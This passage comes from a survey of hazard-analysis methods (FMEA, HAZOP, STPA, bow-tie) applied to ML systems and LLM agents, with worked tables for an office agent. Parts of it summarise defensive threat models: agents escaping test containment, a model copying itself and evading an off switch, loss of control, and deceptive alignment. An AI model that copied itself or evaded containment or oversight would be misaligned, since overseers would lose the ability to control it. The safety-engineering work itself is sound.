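Engineers at the autonomous-vehicle company Torc Robotics and the testing firm TÜV Rheinland extended the process approach to all of model development. Their paper, *Introducing The ML FMEA* (Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, 2025), divides machine learning into eleven steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback on the deployed model, and treats each one as a car maker treats a step on the production line. The technical report ISO TR 5469 had already recommended an FMEA of this kind but gave little guidance on how to do it.

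Their template comes with the failure modes, causes and remedies already filled in. It uses guide words to prompt the analyst, as a HAZOP does. For the data preparation step, the guide word "missing" prompts the analyst to consider poorly handled gaps in the data, which can bias the model. The remedy is a standard cleaning procedure. If a data request goes out late, the model may train on data from the wrong season. If a deployed model keeps learning from live data, it may learn something nobody has validated, so they advise against allowing it.

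A ready-made table saves time and works as a checklist, but its rows have to be general enough for every team. A team building an image generator could tick off "incomplete or insufficient data" without considering that new English words might cause a failure. Rismani and colleagues found that failure by asking about one particular filter.

In 2025 the template used the usual columns for severity, occurrence, detection and RPN, and its designers wrote that they had yet to show its benefits in practice. In *The ML FMEA in Action*, Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues (2026) reported on applications to autonomous vehicles and a humanoid robot. They had added a "Step Zero", in which the team defines the problem and analyses the hazards of the whole system, and a step for constructing the correct answers or reward signals from which the model learns. They had also rewritten the scoring criteria because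 the traditional ones had proved ambiguous for machine learning.

Many of the rows would apply to LLMs, even though the method was not designed for them, because LLM developers also filter data and construct reward signals. The method would be less useful for the office agent, because much of the danger there comes from the permissions and tools that people give the model after training.

### Scoring a model that the user cannot inspect

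The RPN requires three numbers for each row, and a hospital that buys an AI product may have no basis for any of them. Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2024), in *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications*, show how a clinic could proceed anyway. Their example is a model that detects possible tumours in medical scans, which a physician then interprets. It is not an LLM, but the clinic faces the same difficulty with any model whose workings it cannot examine. They use a method that the American Association of Physicists in Medicine (AAPM) developed for radiotherapy. These are five of their rows:

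| What goes wrong | Cause | O | S | D | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong model output | Model is not robust | 3 | 8 | 10 | 240 |
| Wrong model output | Unsuitable input | 2 | 5 | 3 | 30 |
| Wrong model output | Hardware failure | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Physician misinterprets the data | Human error | 3 | 10 | 4 | 120 |
| Physician misinterprets the data | Faulty model output | 6 | 10 | 2 | 120 |

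In the first row, the occurrence score is 3, on the assumption that nobody deliberately attacks the model and that its input data is of the expected kind. Severity is 8 because a missed tumour can lead to the wrong treatment. Detection gets the worst possible score, 10, because the error may well go unnoticed. Mercolli and colleagues chose pessimistic values rather than measuring them, because they assumed they knew nothing about the model's robustness. A clinic able to test the product could replace these values.

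They then use a fault tree to decide where to add controls. A wrong prescription requires both a wrong output and a physician who misses it, so an AND gate joins the two events. The clinic can therefore leave the model as it is and strengthen the physician's check, for example by allowing more time for reading scans or requiring a second signature. If that lowered the detection score from 10 to 2, the RPN would fall from 240 to 48.

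Mercolli and colleagues conclude that even an unreliable model can fit into a safe workflow. This holds only as long as the physicians keep checking its outputs. The over-reliance that worried the Codex analysts could also affect physicians, who may check less carefully after seeing a thousand correct outputs. The detection score should then rise again, even though the model has not changed.

### The objection to multiplying scores

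The scores in an FMEA are ordinal, which means they rank things without measuring the distance between them. Multiplying the scores treats a severity of 8 as twice as bad as a severity of 4, but the scale only establishes that it is worse.

Because a risk priority number (RPN) is the product of the severity, occurrence and detection scores, very different failures can have the same RPN. A rare catastrophe could score 10 × 2 × 3 and a recurring nuisance 3 × 4 × 5, and both would have an RPN of 60. Twenty-four combinations of scores give 60, and the thousand possible combinations produce only 120 different RPNs.

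Rismani and colleagues' appendix contains a good example. It gives RPNs for six failure modes, three each from data processing and integration:

| Failure mode | RPN |
|---|---|
| Sensitive-data filter removes too little | 315 |
| Prompt filter is out of date and misses inappropriate words | 294 |
| Prompt filter misses non-English phrases in Latin letters | 294 |
| Prompt filter rejects harmless prompts | 245 |
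| Sensitive-data filter removes too much, leaving a small dataset | 112 |
| Nobody filters out sensitive data at all | 80 |

The failure at the bottom has the highest possible severity, but its RPN is only 10 × 4 × 2 = 80. Its detection score is low because the developers check for the filter before training starts. The failure above it, the small dataset, has an RPN of 8 × 7 × 2 = 112. If the team relabelled the top level of severity from 10 to 15, the label would still mean "the worst level", but the RPN of the bottom failure would rise to 15 × 4 × 2 = 120 and overtake that of the small dataset. Because the ranking depends on the choice of labels, it contains less information than it appears to.

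The scales can also distort frequencies. On the AAPM scale, an occurrence score of 1 means that a failure happens in less than 0.01 per cent of cases, and a 10 means more than 5 per cent. A failure that scores 10 is over 500 times as frequent as one that scores 1, but its RPN is only ten times as high if their other scores are equal.

Defenders of the RPN can argue that it only needs to sort a long list roughly. Mercolli and colleagues concede that their scores are subjective and doubt that multiplying them is meaningful, yet they use the result to decide where a clinic should focus its effort. This is reasonable for large gaps in their table, since moving every score by one point would not bring the non-robust model (240) down to the level of a hardware failure (5). Rankings based on smaller gaps are much less reliable.

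Another reply is to keep the scores but stop multiplying them. According to ReliaMag's *How to Perform FMEA*, the car industry's 2019 handbook replaced the RPN with "Action Priority", which a team looks up in a table. The table's designers decide how urgent each combination of scores is, so they can give a potential catastrophe high priority even when its occurrence score is low. The risk index for Codex works this way, so the objection does not apply to it. Rismani and colleagues took their scoring scales from the car industry but still multiplied the scores.

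Multiplication is legitimate when the numbers are real quantities. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, give this formula for the risk that an AI system breaks a safety rule:

R ≈ P(violation) × E[severity | violation]

The risk per task is the probability of a violation multiplied by the average severity of the violations that occur. If 1 in 1,000 tasks led to a violation and the average violation cost $2,000, the risk would be $2 per task. The formula requires a measured failure rate and a severity in dollars or some other true unit. Pan and colleagues warn that most agent failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic. The average severity therefore depends on events so rare that a short test may not include any.

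Some analysts leave out likelihood. *A Multiassessment and Multiprofessional Agents Approach for Medical Chatbot Risk Estimation* rates five commonly misclassified chatbot answers by severity alone, on a five-point scale. Touzet and colleagues do much the same in practice in their sample analysis of deceptive alignment, where they rate severity "catastrophic" and occurrence only "low but non-zero", and conclude that the criticality is extreme. Because the occurrence rating is so vague, severity determines the result, and any conceivable catastrophe would rank highest. This may be acceptable for deciding what to investigate next, but it cannot help a developer decide which of two catastrophic risks to prioritize.

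### How far raters agree

A better formula does not help if two analysts would write different tables. Six medical physicists at Ohio State University tested for such differences on a proposed LLM adviser that would answer colleagues' questions about department policies and professional guidelines. *Implementing Generative AI in Radiation Oncology*, by Faught, Klages and colleagues, reports that each physicist listed failure modes separately before the group combined the lists.

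The combined list had 22 failure modes. Only one, the LLM's limited ability to handle changes in policy, appeared on all six physicists' lists, and eleven appeared on a single list. Any one physicist working alone would have missed many of the failures, and a seventh would probably have added more. This is a reason to be cautious about tables that depend mainly on one person, as in the text-to-image study.

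All six then scored the 22 failure modes independently, and the researchers averaged the scores. Fourteen failure modes reached an RPN of 125, the level at which the AAPM guidance suggests closer attention. Because this is almost two-thirds of the list, the threshold does little to set priorities. The abstract does not report how much the six sets of scores differed.

Faught and colleagues also had an LLM analyse itself. It listed ten failure modes, six of which the physicists had also found, and gave nine of the ten RPNs above the threshold of 125. The tenth had a severity of 10 but fell below the threshold, so a reader who looked only at high RPNs would have skipped it. For the six shared failure modes, the LLM's and the physicists' RPNs differed by as much as 144 points, but each pair was on the same side of the threshold.

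Raters may agree more when they can examine real output. Bednarczyk, Gaudet-Blavignac and Lovis (2026), in *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI*, adapted FMECA, a version of FMEA that ranks failures by criticality, to clinical summaries written by LLMs. PulseAugur's *New FMECA framework assesses patient safety risks in AI-generated clinical content* reports that they applied it to hospital discharge summaries that an open LLM had written from real patient data in Geneva. The expert panels reached moderate to substantial agreement on which failures were present, how severe they were and how easily someone would detect them. This is encouraging for the method's consistency, but it does not prove that the experts are right, since people with the same training may overlook the same things.

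### A failure table for agents, without scores

Pan and colleagues designed their "AI-FMEA" for systems that use tools, keep memories and work with other agents. They start from a case in which no single part has evidently failed. A maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the LLM presents it as current, and a technician follows it. To capture failures like this, they sort failures into four levels. Applied to the office agent, the levels might look like this:

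| Level | Office example | Typical controls |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical component | The LLM invents a sales figure | Checking sources; monitoring for changes in the data |
| 2. Operational loop | The agent relies on an old note and skips the check that would have exposed it | Validation steps; undoing actions; passing the task to a person |
| 3. Conduct | The agent sends a file to someone it had no authority to contact | Minimal permissions; an independent check that the agent cannot disable |
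| 4. Network and governance | A warning disappears as several agents summarise one another's messages | Independent verification; automatic interruption of spreading errors |

At level 2, the analyst asks whether the agent carried out its checks and stopped when it should, and at level 3, whether its actions stayed within what somebody had authorised. The distinction is useful because the office agent could pass every check and still send a file to the wrong person if nobody had written a check for recipients. Pan and colleagues recommend describing an agent's job as carefully as a junior operator's, while giving the agent as little authority as untrusted software.

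The AI-FMEA itself has twelve rows. Four of them, in shortened form, are:

| Failure mode | Level | Causes | Signals | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe actions | 2–3 | Ambiguous instructions; too many permissions; mistaken target | Actions outside the task; attempts to delete things | Minimal permissions; human confirmation; rollback |
| Corrupted or stale memory | 2 | Stored notes never expire; contradictions stay unresolved | The agent repeats outdated or unsupported claims | Filtering what enters memory; expiry; deletion |
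| Information loss between agents | 4 | Repeated summarising; free-form messages | Critical facts go missing after a handoff | Structured messages; source excerpts; fewer handoffs |
| Failed test containment | 3–4 | Reduced safeguards; unintended network access; test targets that overlap with real ones | Traffic leaves the test environment | Lists of allowed destinations; automatic isolation |

The other eight are changes in the data, sensitivity to small changes in input, overconfidence, invented content, unsound reasoning, tool failures, harmful group behaviour among agents, and traps that outsiders set in the material agents read.

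Pan and colleagues replaced the classical table's detection score, such as "detection: 6", with a column of signals, such as "traffic leaves the test environment". Signals are more useful to an engineer because they describe something to monitor. But they also dropped the effects column and the other scores, so the table no longer shows the consequences of each failure or ranks failures by priority. Omitting the scores is consistent with their general view that incident reports can reveal causes but cannot supply failure rates unless someone also records how much people used the system.

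The rows are also broad. "Unsafe actions" covers almost everything that could go wrong with the office agent's sending tool. Specific failures, such as choosing the wrong recipient, each need a different control, so the agent's developers would have to identify them by doing the FMEA themselves, with the twelve rows as prompts.

Severity ratings do not necessarily show developers which failures to address first. Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, also list twelve failures of agents, such as deleting active files because their names matched the word "old". They rate five as "critical" and seven as "high", so a developer with limited time would learn little from the ratings about where to start. They describe the ratings as illustrative and note that actual severity depends on where the agent works.

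### Foresight and hindsight

Pan and colleagues' row on failed test containment describes a failure that had already happened. Their paper opens with recent incidents in which agents under cybersecurity evaluation got past their containment or affected real systems, and the causes listed in the row closely match those incidents. They also cite a consultancy's report with nonexistent references and an airline chatbot that gave a customer wrong information, and their table has a row for invented content. Recording known failures is a normal use of FMEA, and the containment row may help the next laboratory prevent a repeat, but it is not evidence that FMEA would have predicted the incidents.

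The English-word failure is better evidence of foresight, because the analysts knew of no earlier report of it. However, they did not show that a real filter removes such words. Rismani and colleagues compared their findings with research and press coverage, which can confirm only failures that others already knew about. They acknowledge that full validation is hard for failures that have not yet occurred.

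Some researchers start from observed failures instead. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) examined the errors of an LLM-based system that reviewed patients' medication in the British health service. The study found 178 failures in 148 patients' cases and derived five categories from them. A clinician then judged how much harm, from none to death, each failure would probably have caused if someone had followed the system's advice without further review. Because this method records failures that have occurred, researchers can count how often each kind happens. But it misses failures too rare to appear among the patients studied, and it identifies the others too late to prevent those occurrences.

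If developers dated and published their FMEA before release, anyone could later calculate what share of the observed failures it had listed. None of these studies made that comparison. Developers could test some rows of the FMEA sooner and more simply. For example, to check the English-word failure, they could run the language filter over sentences that contain recent slang and count how many it removes.

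## HAZOP and the problem of open-ended behaviour

No one appears to have published a full HAZOP of a chatbot or an LLM agent. Papers that combine HAZOP with LLMs usually have the model write worksheets for a process plant. For example, Lee, Park and colleagues tested four LLMs on the same plant diagram in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* The nearest published analyses cover robots and an underwater vehicle. The guide words from those analyses transfer quite well to the office agent, except for the text it writes.

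### Guide words for robots and neural networks

In the robot studies, Guiochet applied guide words to the messages between a person and a robot, and to the conditions for each task. A message can be a button press, a spoken command or a push on the robot's handles. Each message has a place in a sequence, a time, a sender and a receiver, and it may carry values such as a force. The guide word "other than", applied to the receiver, means the message goes to the wrong one, while "as well as" means it goes to both the right one and a wrong one.

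Three projects used this method, with these results for messages:

| System | Messages | Deviations considered | Deviations the analyst could interpret | Deviations that led to a recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory robot (PHRIENDS) | 91 | 1,397 | 589 | 274 |
| Walking aid (MIRAS) | 52 | 676 | 163 | 85 |
| Factory robot (SAPHARI) | 122 | 2,196 | 87 | 36 |

The share of deviations that led to a recommendation ranges from less than 2 per cent to 20 per cent across the three systems, although Guiochet considered them about equally complex. A different analyst did each study, which may explain part of the spread. Each study took less than half a month of one person's work. For the walking aid, the analyst found every hazard that a workshop of safety and robot experts had found, as well as new ones, such as the robot getting in the way of medical staff treating someone.

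Qi, Conmy and colleagues (2022), in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, applied guide words to machine learning itself. Their case was an underwater vehicle that finds a dock and steers into it, using a neural network to locate objects in camera images. They split the vehicle into three levels and ran a HAZOP on each:

| Level | Parts examined | Sample deviation | Effect | Suggested control |
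|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole system | User, hardware, data transmission | No action, because no camera data arrives | The current pushes the vehicle off course | A second, acoustic guidance system |
| Development of the model | Data collection, labelling, settings, deployment | Wrong label | Low accuracy | A check on the labels |
| Inside the network | Feature extraction, object detection | Imprecise extraction | Wrong outputs | More layers |

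Below the top level, the researchers had to change the guide words. They applied "more" and "less" to amounts of data instead of water, and added "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete", "incapable" (some data cannot be labelled) and "perturbed" (an attacker has altered the data).

The entries become less useful at the deeper levels. An engineer can fit an acoustic guidance system and test it, but an engineer advised to add layers still does not know which outputs will be wrong or whether the extra layers will correct them. Qi and colleagues let analysts skip the innermost level if analysis at the other two has already dealt with every hazard.

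They also tried to trace causes between levels by matching guide words. "No action" by the vehicle, for instance, might result from "no localisation" by the network. But they concede that the choice of guide words is subjective, and the match fails when two analysts describe the same problem in different words. As an alternative, they sketched a probability model with illustrative numbers.

The underwater vehicle still had a clear design intent. It had one task, and anyone on the team could say what would count as a wrong position for the dock.

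Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, deal with LLM products directly. They start from the standard formula for yearly risk:

R = Σ fᵢcᵢ

Here fᵢ is how often event i happens in a year and cᵢ is its consequence, and the sum runs over every possible adverse event. Gutfraind and Bier argue that nobody can list all those events for an LLM product, especially when attackers adapt to its defences. They propose more than 100 strategies that do not depend on probabilities, taken from nuclear engineering, medicine and other fields. An earlier project tried the same catalogue on an LLM product that sometimes invented content. The reviewers judged 15 per cent of the strategies both highly promising and new to the project.

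Gutfraind and Bier suggest HAZOP among other techniques, but describe it only briefly. It solves half of the problem they raise, because a HAZOP team doesn't need frequencies but still has to list the deviations.

### A HAZOP of the office agent's "send message" step

The intended operation of this step is that the agent sends the text and files the employee asked for, to the people the employee named, when the employee wanted, and with the employee's approval. That sentence contains four attributes: recipient, content, timing and authority. Combining each of them with seven common guide words gives 28 cells:

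| Guide word | Recipient | Content | Timing | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Nobody receives the message | The message is empty | The agent never sends it | Nobody approved it |
| More | More people than intended | More figures than requested | The agent sends it repeatedly | The agent reuses one approval for later messages |
| Less | Fewer people than intended | Fewer figures than requested | One reminder instead of four | The agent asks again about an approved message |
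| As well as | The auditor and a stranger | The right file and a confidential one | On time, and again a week later | The agent follows the employee's instruction and an outsider's |
| Part of | One of the auditor's two offices | The figures without the warning that they are provisional | Only the first half of a series | The employee approved the text but not the file |
| Reverse | The message comes back to the employee | "We accept" instead of "we decline" | The agent sends first and asks afterwards | The employee refused, and the agent sends it anyway |
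| Other than | The wrong person | Any other text or file | The wrong day | Only an outsider asked for it |

Some cells overlap, such as "less" and "part of" for the recipient. Guiochet found similar repetition in the robot studies and did not mind it, because the aim is to list hazards, regardless of which guide word produced each entry.

Most of the cells for recipient, timing and authority lead to requirements that a programmer can build and a tester can check:

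- Recipient, "more", "as well as" and "other than": the mail software compares the addresses with those the employee approved, and refuses to send if they differ.
- Timing, "more": each approval has a number that the mail software accepts only once.
- Timing, "reverse": the sending tool stays locked until the software has recorded an approval.
- Authority, "part of": the approval screen shows the attachments, and any later change to the text or files cancels the approval.
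- Authority, "reverse": a refusal deletes the draft.
- Authority, "other than": only a click by the employee counts as approval, whatever an incoming email says.

These requirements depend on the approval step, not on how the LLM works. The instruction "Send this to the auditor" doesn't specify an address, so the software has nothing exact to compare against until the employee approves one. If the employee approves a wrong address without reading it, the comparison will succeed and the file will go to the wrong person.

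An agent with twelve tools, each with four attributes, would have 12 × 28 = 336 cells. A team could readily examine that many, since the analysts in the robot projects each considered between 676 and 2,196 deviations of messages. At the rates in those projects, 336 cells would produce between 5 and 66 recommendations. The count leaves out harms that need two steps, such as reading a confidential file and then quoting it in a message. Twelve tools form 144 ordered pairs, before the team applies any guide words to them.

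The content column is harder. A few of its cells lead to simple checks, such as having the software refuse to send an empty message or a file that the employee did not approve. But the last cell, "content, other than intended", covers an open-ended range of deviations. The message might contain an invented sales figure, a promise that binds the company, or an insult. It might give the right figures but also reveal planned redundancies. Or it might contain an instruction aimed at the auditor's agent. Each of these needs a different control, and the team has no rule for deciding when the list is complete.

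This happens because harmful messages do not lie on a single scale, not because there are so many possible messages. The tank also has infinitely many wrong levels, but they all lie on one scale, so a single alarm at 95 per cent covers them. The harm a message does also depends on who reads it, since a sentence that is routine for an auditor may be damaging if a journalist sees it.

For the robots, Guiochet defined the same guide word narrowly. Applied to the values in a message, "other than" meant that their type or number differed from what the receiver expected. In the first factory project, the analyst could interpret 98 of 112 such deviations, a higher share than for any other guide word applied to messages. An email program accepts any text, so checking type and number would not catch a message that ruins the company.

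The team can still write down the content deviations it thinks of and add checks for some of them. The software could compare every number in the covering note with the spreadsheet, or search outgoing text for bank details. These checks are worth having, but the team will stop listing deviations because it has run out of time, not because the list is complete, and the worksheet will not show how much it missed.

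### The design-intent argument

The content column illustrates a general argument against using HAZOP on general-purpose AI. Qi and colleagues state its first premise, that HAZOP assumes problems arise only when a system deviates from its design intent.

Suppose the developer of a general-purpose LLM states the intent as "the model gives helpful answers and avoids harmful ones". Applying the guide word "other than" to that intent gives "the model gives harmful answers", which only restates the question the team is trying to answer.

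Even a perfect statement of intent would leave another gap, because a system can do harm while working exactly as intended. Khlaaf (2023) makes this point in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, published by the security firm Trail of Bits, against AI developers who equate safety with a model doing what they meant it to do. Khlaaf argues that in safety engineering, an assessment has to cover harm from intended behaviour as well as from failures.

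The office agent could do harm in this way if a manager had it write to 300 employees and press each of them to withdraw a complaint. The messages would intimidate the employees, but none of the 28 cells would apply, because every message would reach the right person on the right day, say what the manager wanted and have the manager's approval.

One objection is that this describes HAZOP too mechanically, since a good team discusses more than the cells. Menon and Rainer (2025) built a family of methods, X-HAZOP, on that idea. X-HAZOP focuses on the creative discussion that the guide words prompt, and applies the words to people and processes as well as technology. A team working this way could well notice the intimidated employees.

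However, the result would then depend mostly on who was on the study team. According to ASEMS's *HAZOP*, guidance for the UK Ministry of Defence, ICI developed the method because its earlier techniques depended too heavily on the people in the team. A looser HAZOP gives up some of that improvement for wider coverage. This may be worthwhile for an LLM, but the guide words are then weak evidence that the team has covered everything.

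Other analysts add guide words. In slides for Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which do not necessarily reflect its policy, Chambers (2025) suggests "misinterpretation", "overconfidence" and "drift" for AI systems. A team studying the office agent might use "misinterpretation" to consider a request to write to "Sam" when the company has two Sams, and "overconfidence" to consider the agent picking one without asking.

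These prompts are useful, but they do not supply the missing intent. A team can identify a misinterpretation of a request only if it knows the correct interpretation. "Drift" comes closer to solving the problem because the team can use a record of past behaviour in place of a specification, comparing the agent's behaviour this month with last month's. But this comparison will not reveal a fault the agent has had from its first day, such as writing indiscreet covering notes.

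### Narrowing the operating envelope

Khlaaf proposes assessing an AI system for one stated use at a time. The idea comes from automated driving, where an "operational design domain" sets out the conditions in which a vehicle is designed to work. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in a storm. Aircraft regulators likewise approve a particular design against particular requirements and have no standard assessment for vehicles in general. Khlaaf calls the risks of general-purpose models "intractable" without such limits, because the models have too many possible applications.

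To describe the operating envelope of an AI system, Khlaaf proposes five categories:

- the application, such as health or law
- the people involved, from end users to those whose data trained the model
- the "vector", meaning the part of the system through which harm arises or spreads
- protected characteristics, such as age or disability
- assets, such as data and money

Each row of the hazard table has a field for each category. In one sample row, the application is health, the vector is training data and the protected characteristic is race. The hazard is that the training data does not properly represent some groups, so a skin-cancer classifier may miss cancers on non-white skin.

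The fields for people and protected characteristics partly address the objection that harm can occur without failure, because they lead the analyst to ask who could be hurt whether or not anything has deviated from the plan. An analyst filling in the "people" field for the manager's 300 emails, for example, would have to consider the employees who receive them.

Even for a single application, the search is long. Khlaaf asks assessors to work through all the categories and consider how they interact. The baseline lists contain eight main kinds of people, six vectors, 19 protected characteristics and seven assets, which gives 8 × 6 × 19 × 7 = 6,384 combinations of one entry from each list. Most will contain nothing of interest, but the assessors have to decide which to skip. Khlaaf also treats estimating likelihood as outside the paper's scope.

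The company could restrict what the office agent can do until a HAZOP team can list every way the content of its emails could deviate from what was intended. Suppose the mail software lets the agent write only to the auditors, at twelve addresses, and attach files from only one folder. The text is a template with blanks for the quarter and the file name. "Content, other than intended" now means the wrong quarter, the wrong file or nonsense in a blank, and a HAZOP team can deal with all of these.

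The agent has also lost most of its usefulness. Once the employee wants a covering note in free text, the possible deviations in the cell are open-ended again. Developers who restrict their agents to a few tools or to known users accept a milder version of this trade-off.

The software also has to enforce the limits. If the company only writes "use this agent for audit correspondence" in a policy or a prompt, the agent can still write to anyone about anything, and the hazard analysis will cover a narrower system than the one in use.

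A less drastic response is to analyse the application and treat the LLM as a single part that may produce any text. Rismani and colleagues treated an image model this way in their FMEA. The approach works well for a message's recipient, timing and authority, which ordinary software can check, but less well for its content, because no other part of the application can check whether the covering note says what it should.

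Gutfraind and Bier suggest designs that limit harm even when nobody has foreseen its cause. Engineers build lifts with a margin of strength so they don't have to predict exactly how people will load them. For LLM products, Gutfraind and Bier propose using several different filters on inputs and outputs, and switching to a safe state, such as handing over to a person, whenever something unusual happens.

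The office agent could, for instance, hold every external message for ten minutes so that the employee can cancel it. This control can stop an insult, a false promise and many other errors that the HAZOP team never listed. It fails when the employee does not notice the error in time, and it does not stop the manager's emails, because the manager would not want to cancel them.

### STPA as an alternative

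STPA avoids the first premise of the design-intent argument. Analysts start with the losses people want to prevent, then look for commands that could lead to them. A command can be unsafe even if it is exactly what the designers intended. If the analysts list "employees suffer intimidation" as a loss, the analysis covers the manager's emails.

STPA also draws attention to feedback. Suppose the office agent's approval screen shows a summary of each message, written by the LLM. The employee is then checking the LLM using information the LLM supplied. If the summary omits the remark about redundancies, the employee will approve the message in good faith. The authority column of the HAZOP worksheet would show no problem, because the employee did give approval. An STPA analyst would draw the path by which the employee learns what the agent is about to do, and would see that it runs through the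 LLM. The remedy is to have ordinary software display the actual message.

STPA does not make the content problem disappear, however. Its analysts consider four ways in which a command can be unsafe:

- the controller does not give it when it is needed
- the controller gives it when it is unsafe
- the controller gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order
- the controller stops it too soon or continues it too long

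For "send message", the second entry becomes "the agent sends a message whose content would cause a loss", and the analyst must then specify which content would do so. There are now four cells instead of 28, but this one still includes all the cases that made the content column endless.

In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) applied STPA to their own product, a tool that uses LLMs to draft STPA analyses of other systems. They call this approach "meta-STPA". The controllers in their analysis were the LLM, a set of automatic checks, a step that compares the answers of several models, a gate that can block the release of a report, and the engineer on call.

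The analysis identified several hazards around the LLM. The tool might fail to record a call to the model, or it might email a report while the checks still showed errors. Someone might steer the results by tampering with the description of the system under study. Two documents might come from different versions of the model without anyone noticing.

A HAZOP could have found some of these. Applying the guide word "early" to the step of emailing a report points to the case where the report goes out before anyone has fixed its errors. The mismatch between model versions is harder to find with guide words, because each document may look correct and the problem appears only when someone compares the two.

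Tetteh and colleagues turned the hazards into eight rules for the tool, such as recording the model version for every run, and linked each rule to the code that enforces it. They also derived 21 rules for how the tool should write its analyses. On 20 prompts designed to provoke unsafe behaviour, these 21 rules raised the tool's average safety score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2, while a general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest made no measurable difference. This suggests that specific rules from a hazard analysis can improve safety more than broad ones, although the researchers wrote both the rules and the scoring guide.

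Their experiments also show how much an STPA can depend on the analyst. They gave four LLMs the same description of the tool and the same instructions. The shortest analyses had 48 unsafe control actions and the longest had 248. The tool's ordinary software creates four slots for every command the LLM identifies, so that the LLM cannot skip one of the four types. The totals therefore imply that the LLMs identified between 12 and 62 commands. Every analysis covered all four types for each command it listed, but the analyses differed in which commands they listed.

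The wording of the description also affected the results. When the researchers expanded it from 227 to 490 words without adding any components, the number of unsafe control actions rose from 48 to 80. A keyword search found all eight of their rules in the results, up from three. They had no analysis by human experts for comparison, so we don't know whether the longer lists were better. The analysts were LLMs in every run, and human teams might vary less. Still, human analysts also have to decide what counts as a controller and a command before they can apply the method.

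*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), a study of coding agents, suggests that STPA needs to be used alongside other techniques. It considers a developer of advanced AI that uses agents to write its code and run its research. It defines loss of control as the inability to constrain, audit, reverse or halt the agents' changes in time to prevent serious harm. STPA suits this definition well because the definition concerns the people and procedures around the agents and does not require a component to fail.

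The researchers applied STPA together with the related methods STECA, which analyses a system while it is still a concept, and FRAM, which studies how normal variations in everyday work can combine. The three methods produced complementary findings, so an analyst using only STPA would have missed some of them. The researchers reconstructed the scenario from public material, and people inside a real company might draw the control structure differently.

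STPA also takes a lot of work, which Tetteh and colleagues call tedious and regard as the main limit on its use, rather than any lack of value. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, observe that practitioners seldom look for the hazards of machine-learning products before harm occurs, even though FMEA and STPA offer systematic ways to do so. They propose using LLMs to help with this work. The differences between the four LLMs that analysed the same tool are a reason to check LLM-generated analyses carefully.

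STPA gives analysts a better starting point than design intent for finding harm that occurs without any failure, but it does not rank the results. An analyst with 248 unsafe control actions and time to deal with ten still needs to know how severe and how likely the harm from each would be.

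## Bow-tie diagrams and interviews with developers

Unlike an STPA, a bow-tie analysis starts with a single unwanted event that someone already considers important, and focuses on the controls around it. The main evidence on its use with agents comes from IBM, where 35 developers each drew a bow-tie for one risk of their own product.

### The case for bow-ties

Koessler and Schuett recommended the bow-tie diagram to companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at least as well as people on a wide variety of cognitive tasks. They started from an international standard on risk assessment, added methods from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, and narrowed a list of more than 100 techniques to ten. The ten included the bow-tie but not FMEA, HAZOP or fault trees.

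This looks inconsistent, because they described the left side of a bow-tie as a fault tree. They answer that a bow-tie adds the controls, including ongoing work such as audits and training. An analyst can then judge how much risk remains, and managers or auditors can understand the result.

In one of their examples, a model copies itself during or just after training. It might have access to the training software or to additional hardware, or it might persuade someone to provide access. The preventive controls include cutting the machines off from outside networks and requiring several people to authorise access. If the model copies itself anyway, the copies might evade the off switch or go unnoticed. The controls for limiting these consequences are automatic detection of copies, an incident response plan and, again, physical access controls. A model that has already got past the access controls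 on the left of the diagram may also get past those on the right, so there may be less protection than the diagram shows.

The other example concerns customers who evade API rate limits. They might open several accounts, steal other customers' keys or use one key on many devices. Authentication and a cap on how many devices can use a key at once would make this harder, while alerts for unusual usage and account suspensions would limit the damage. This is a good use of the technique because it examines how rate limits, which OpenAI's table for Codex listed as a control, could fail.

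Two other published examples show how easily an analyst can misplace a control. In *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) choose the event "an AI provides information on how to create dangerous bioweapons". They list censorship of the model's output on the right, among the controls that limit harm after the event. But censoring the output would prevent the event by keeping the information from the user, so it belongs on the left. Touzet and colleagues draw a bow-tie for the event that people lose effective control over a powerful agent, and they include human oversight among the controls on the right. If people have lost control, the analyst cannot count on their oversight to limit the consequences.

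Koessler and Schuett concede that a bow-tie leaves out interactions between causes, consequences and controls. They consider it unsuitable for risks such as competition between AI companies, where one company's actions change what the others do. They also concede that drawing a bow-tie may often only record what people already know. This is likely because the team names the event before it starts and has no guide words to lead it to other events. Companies also have to protect finished diagrams that would help an attacker.

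A more elaborate version of the diagram partly addresses the problem by adding "escalation factors", which are conditions that could make a control fail, and further controls against those conditions. For the storage tank, noise in the pump room would be an escalation factor for the high-level alarm, and a flashing light would be a control against it.

### How the IBM developers drew their diagrams

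Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers from different product teams at IBM for *The Perils of Agency*. All of them had already worked on the risks of a user-facing agent. Customer support and information technology were the most common fields, with seven developers each.

Before the interview, each developer chose the three principles, such as fairness or accountability, that were most concerning for the product. The developer then rated the relevance of risks that the researchers had taken from an existing catalogue, the AI Risk Atlas, and matched to the principles. The researchers randomly picked five of the risks rated as relevant, and the developer ranked them during the interview, which lasted about an hour.

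For the bow-tie, the developer took one of the five risks that the team had tried to reduce and placed it in the middle of an online whiteboard. The developer then added its causes and the controls that the team had applied to each cause, followed by the consequences, the people they would affect, and the controls that reduced each consequence. The interviewer asked about the difficulties and trade-offs of every control. Afterwards, three researchers sorted the answers into themes and counted how many developers had raised each one.

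The paper does not report which risk each developer drew. The following bow-tie is therefore a reconstruction that combines remarks from several developers around the risk that the agent passes confidential data to an outside tool. Some of the causes and consequences are inferred from the controls.

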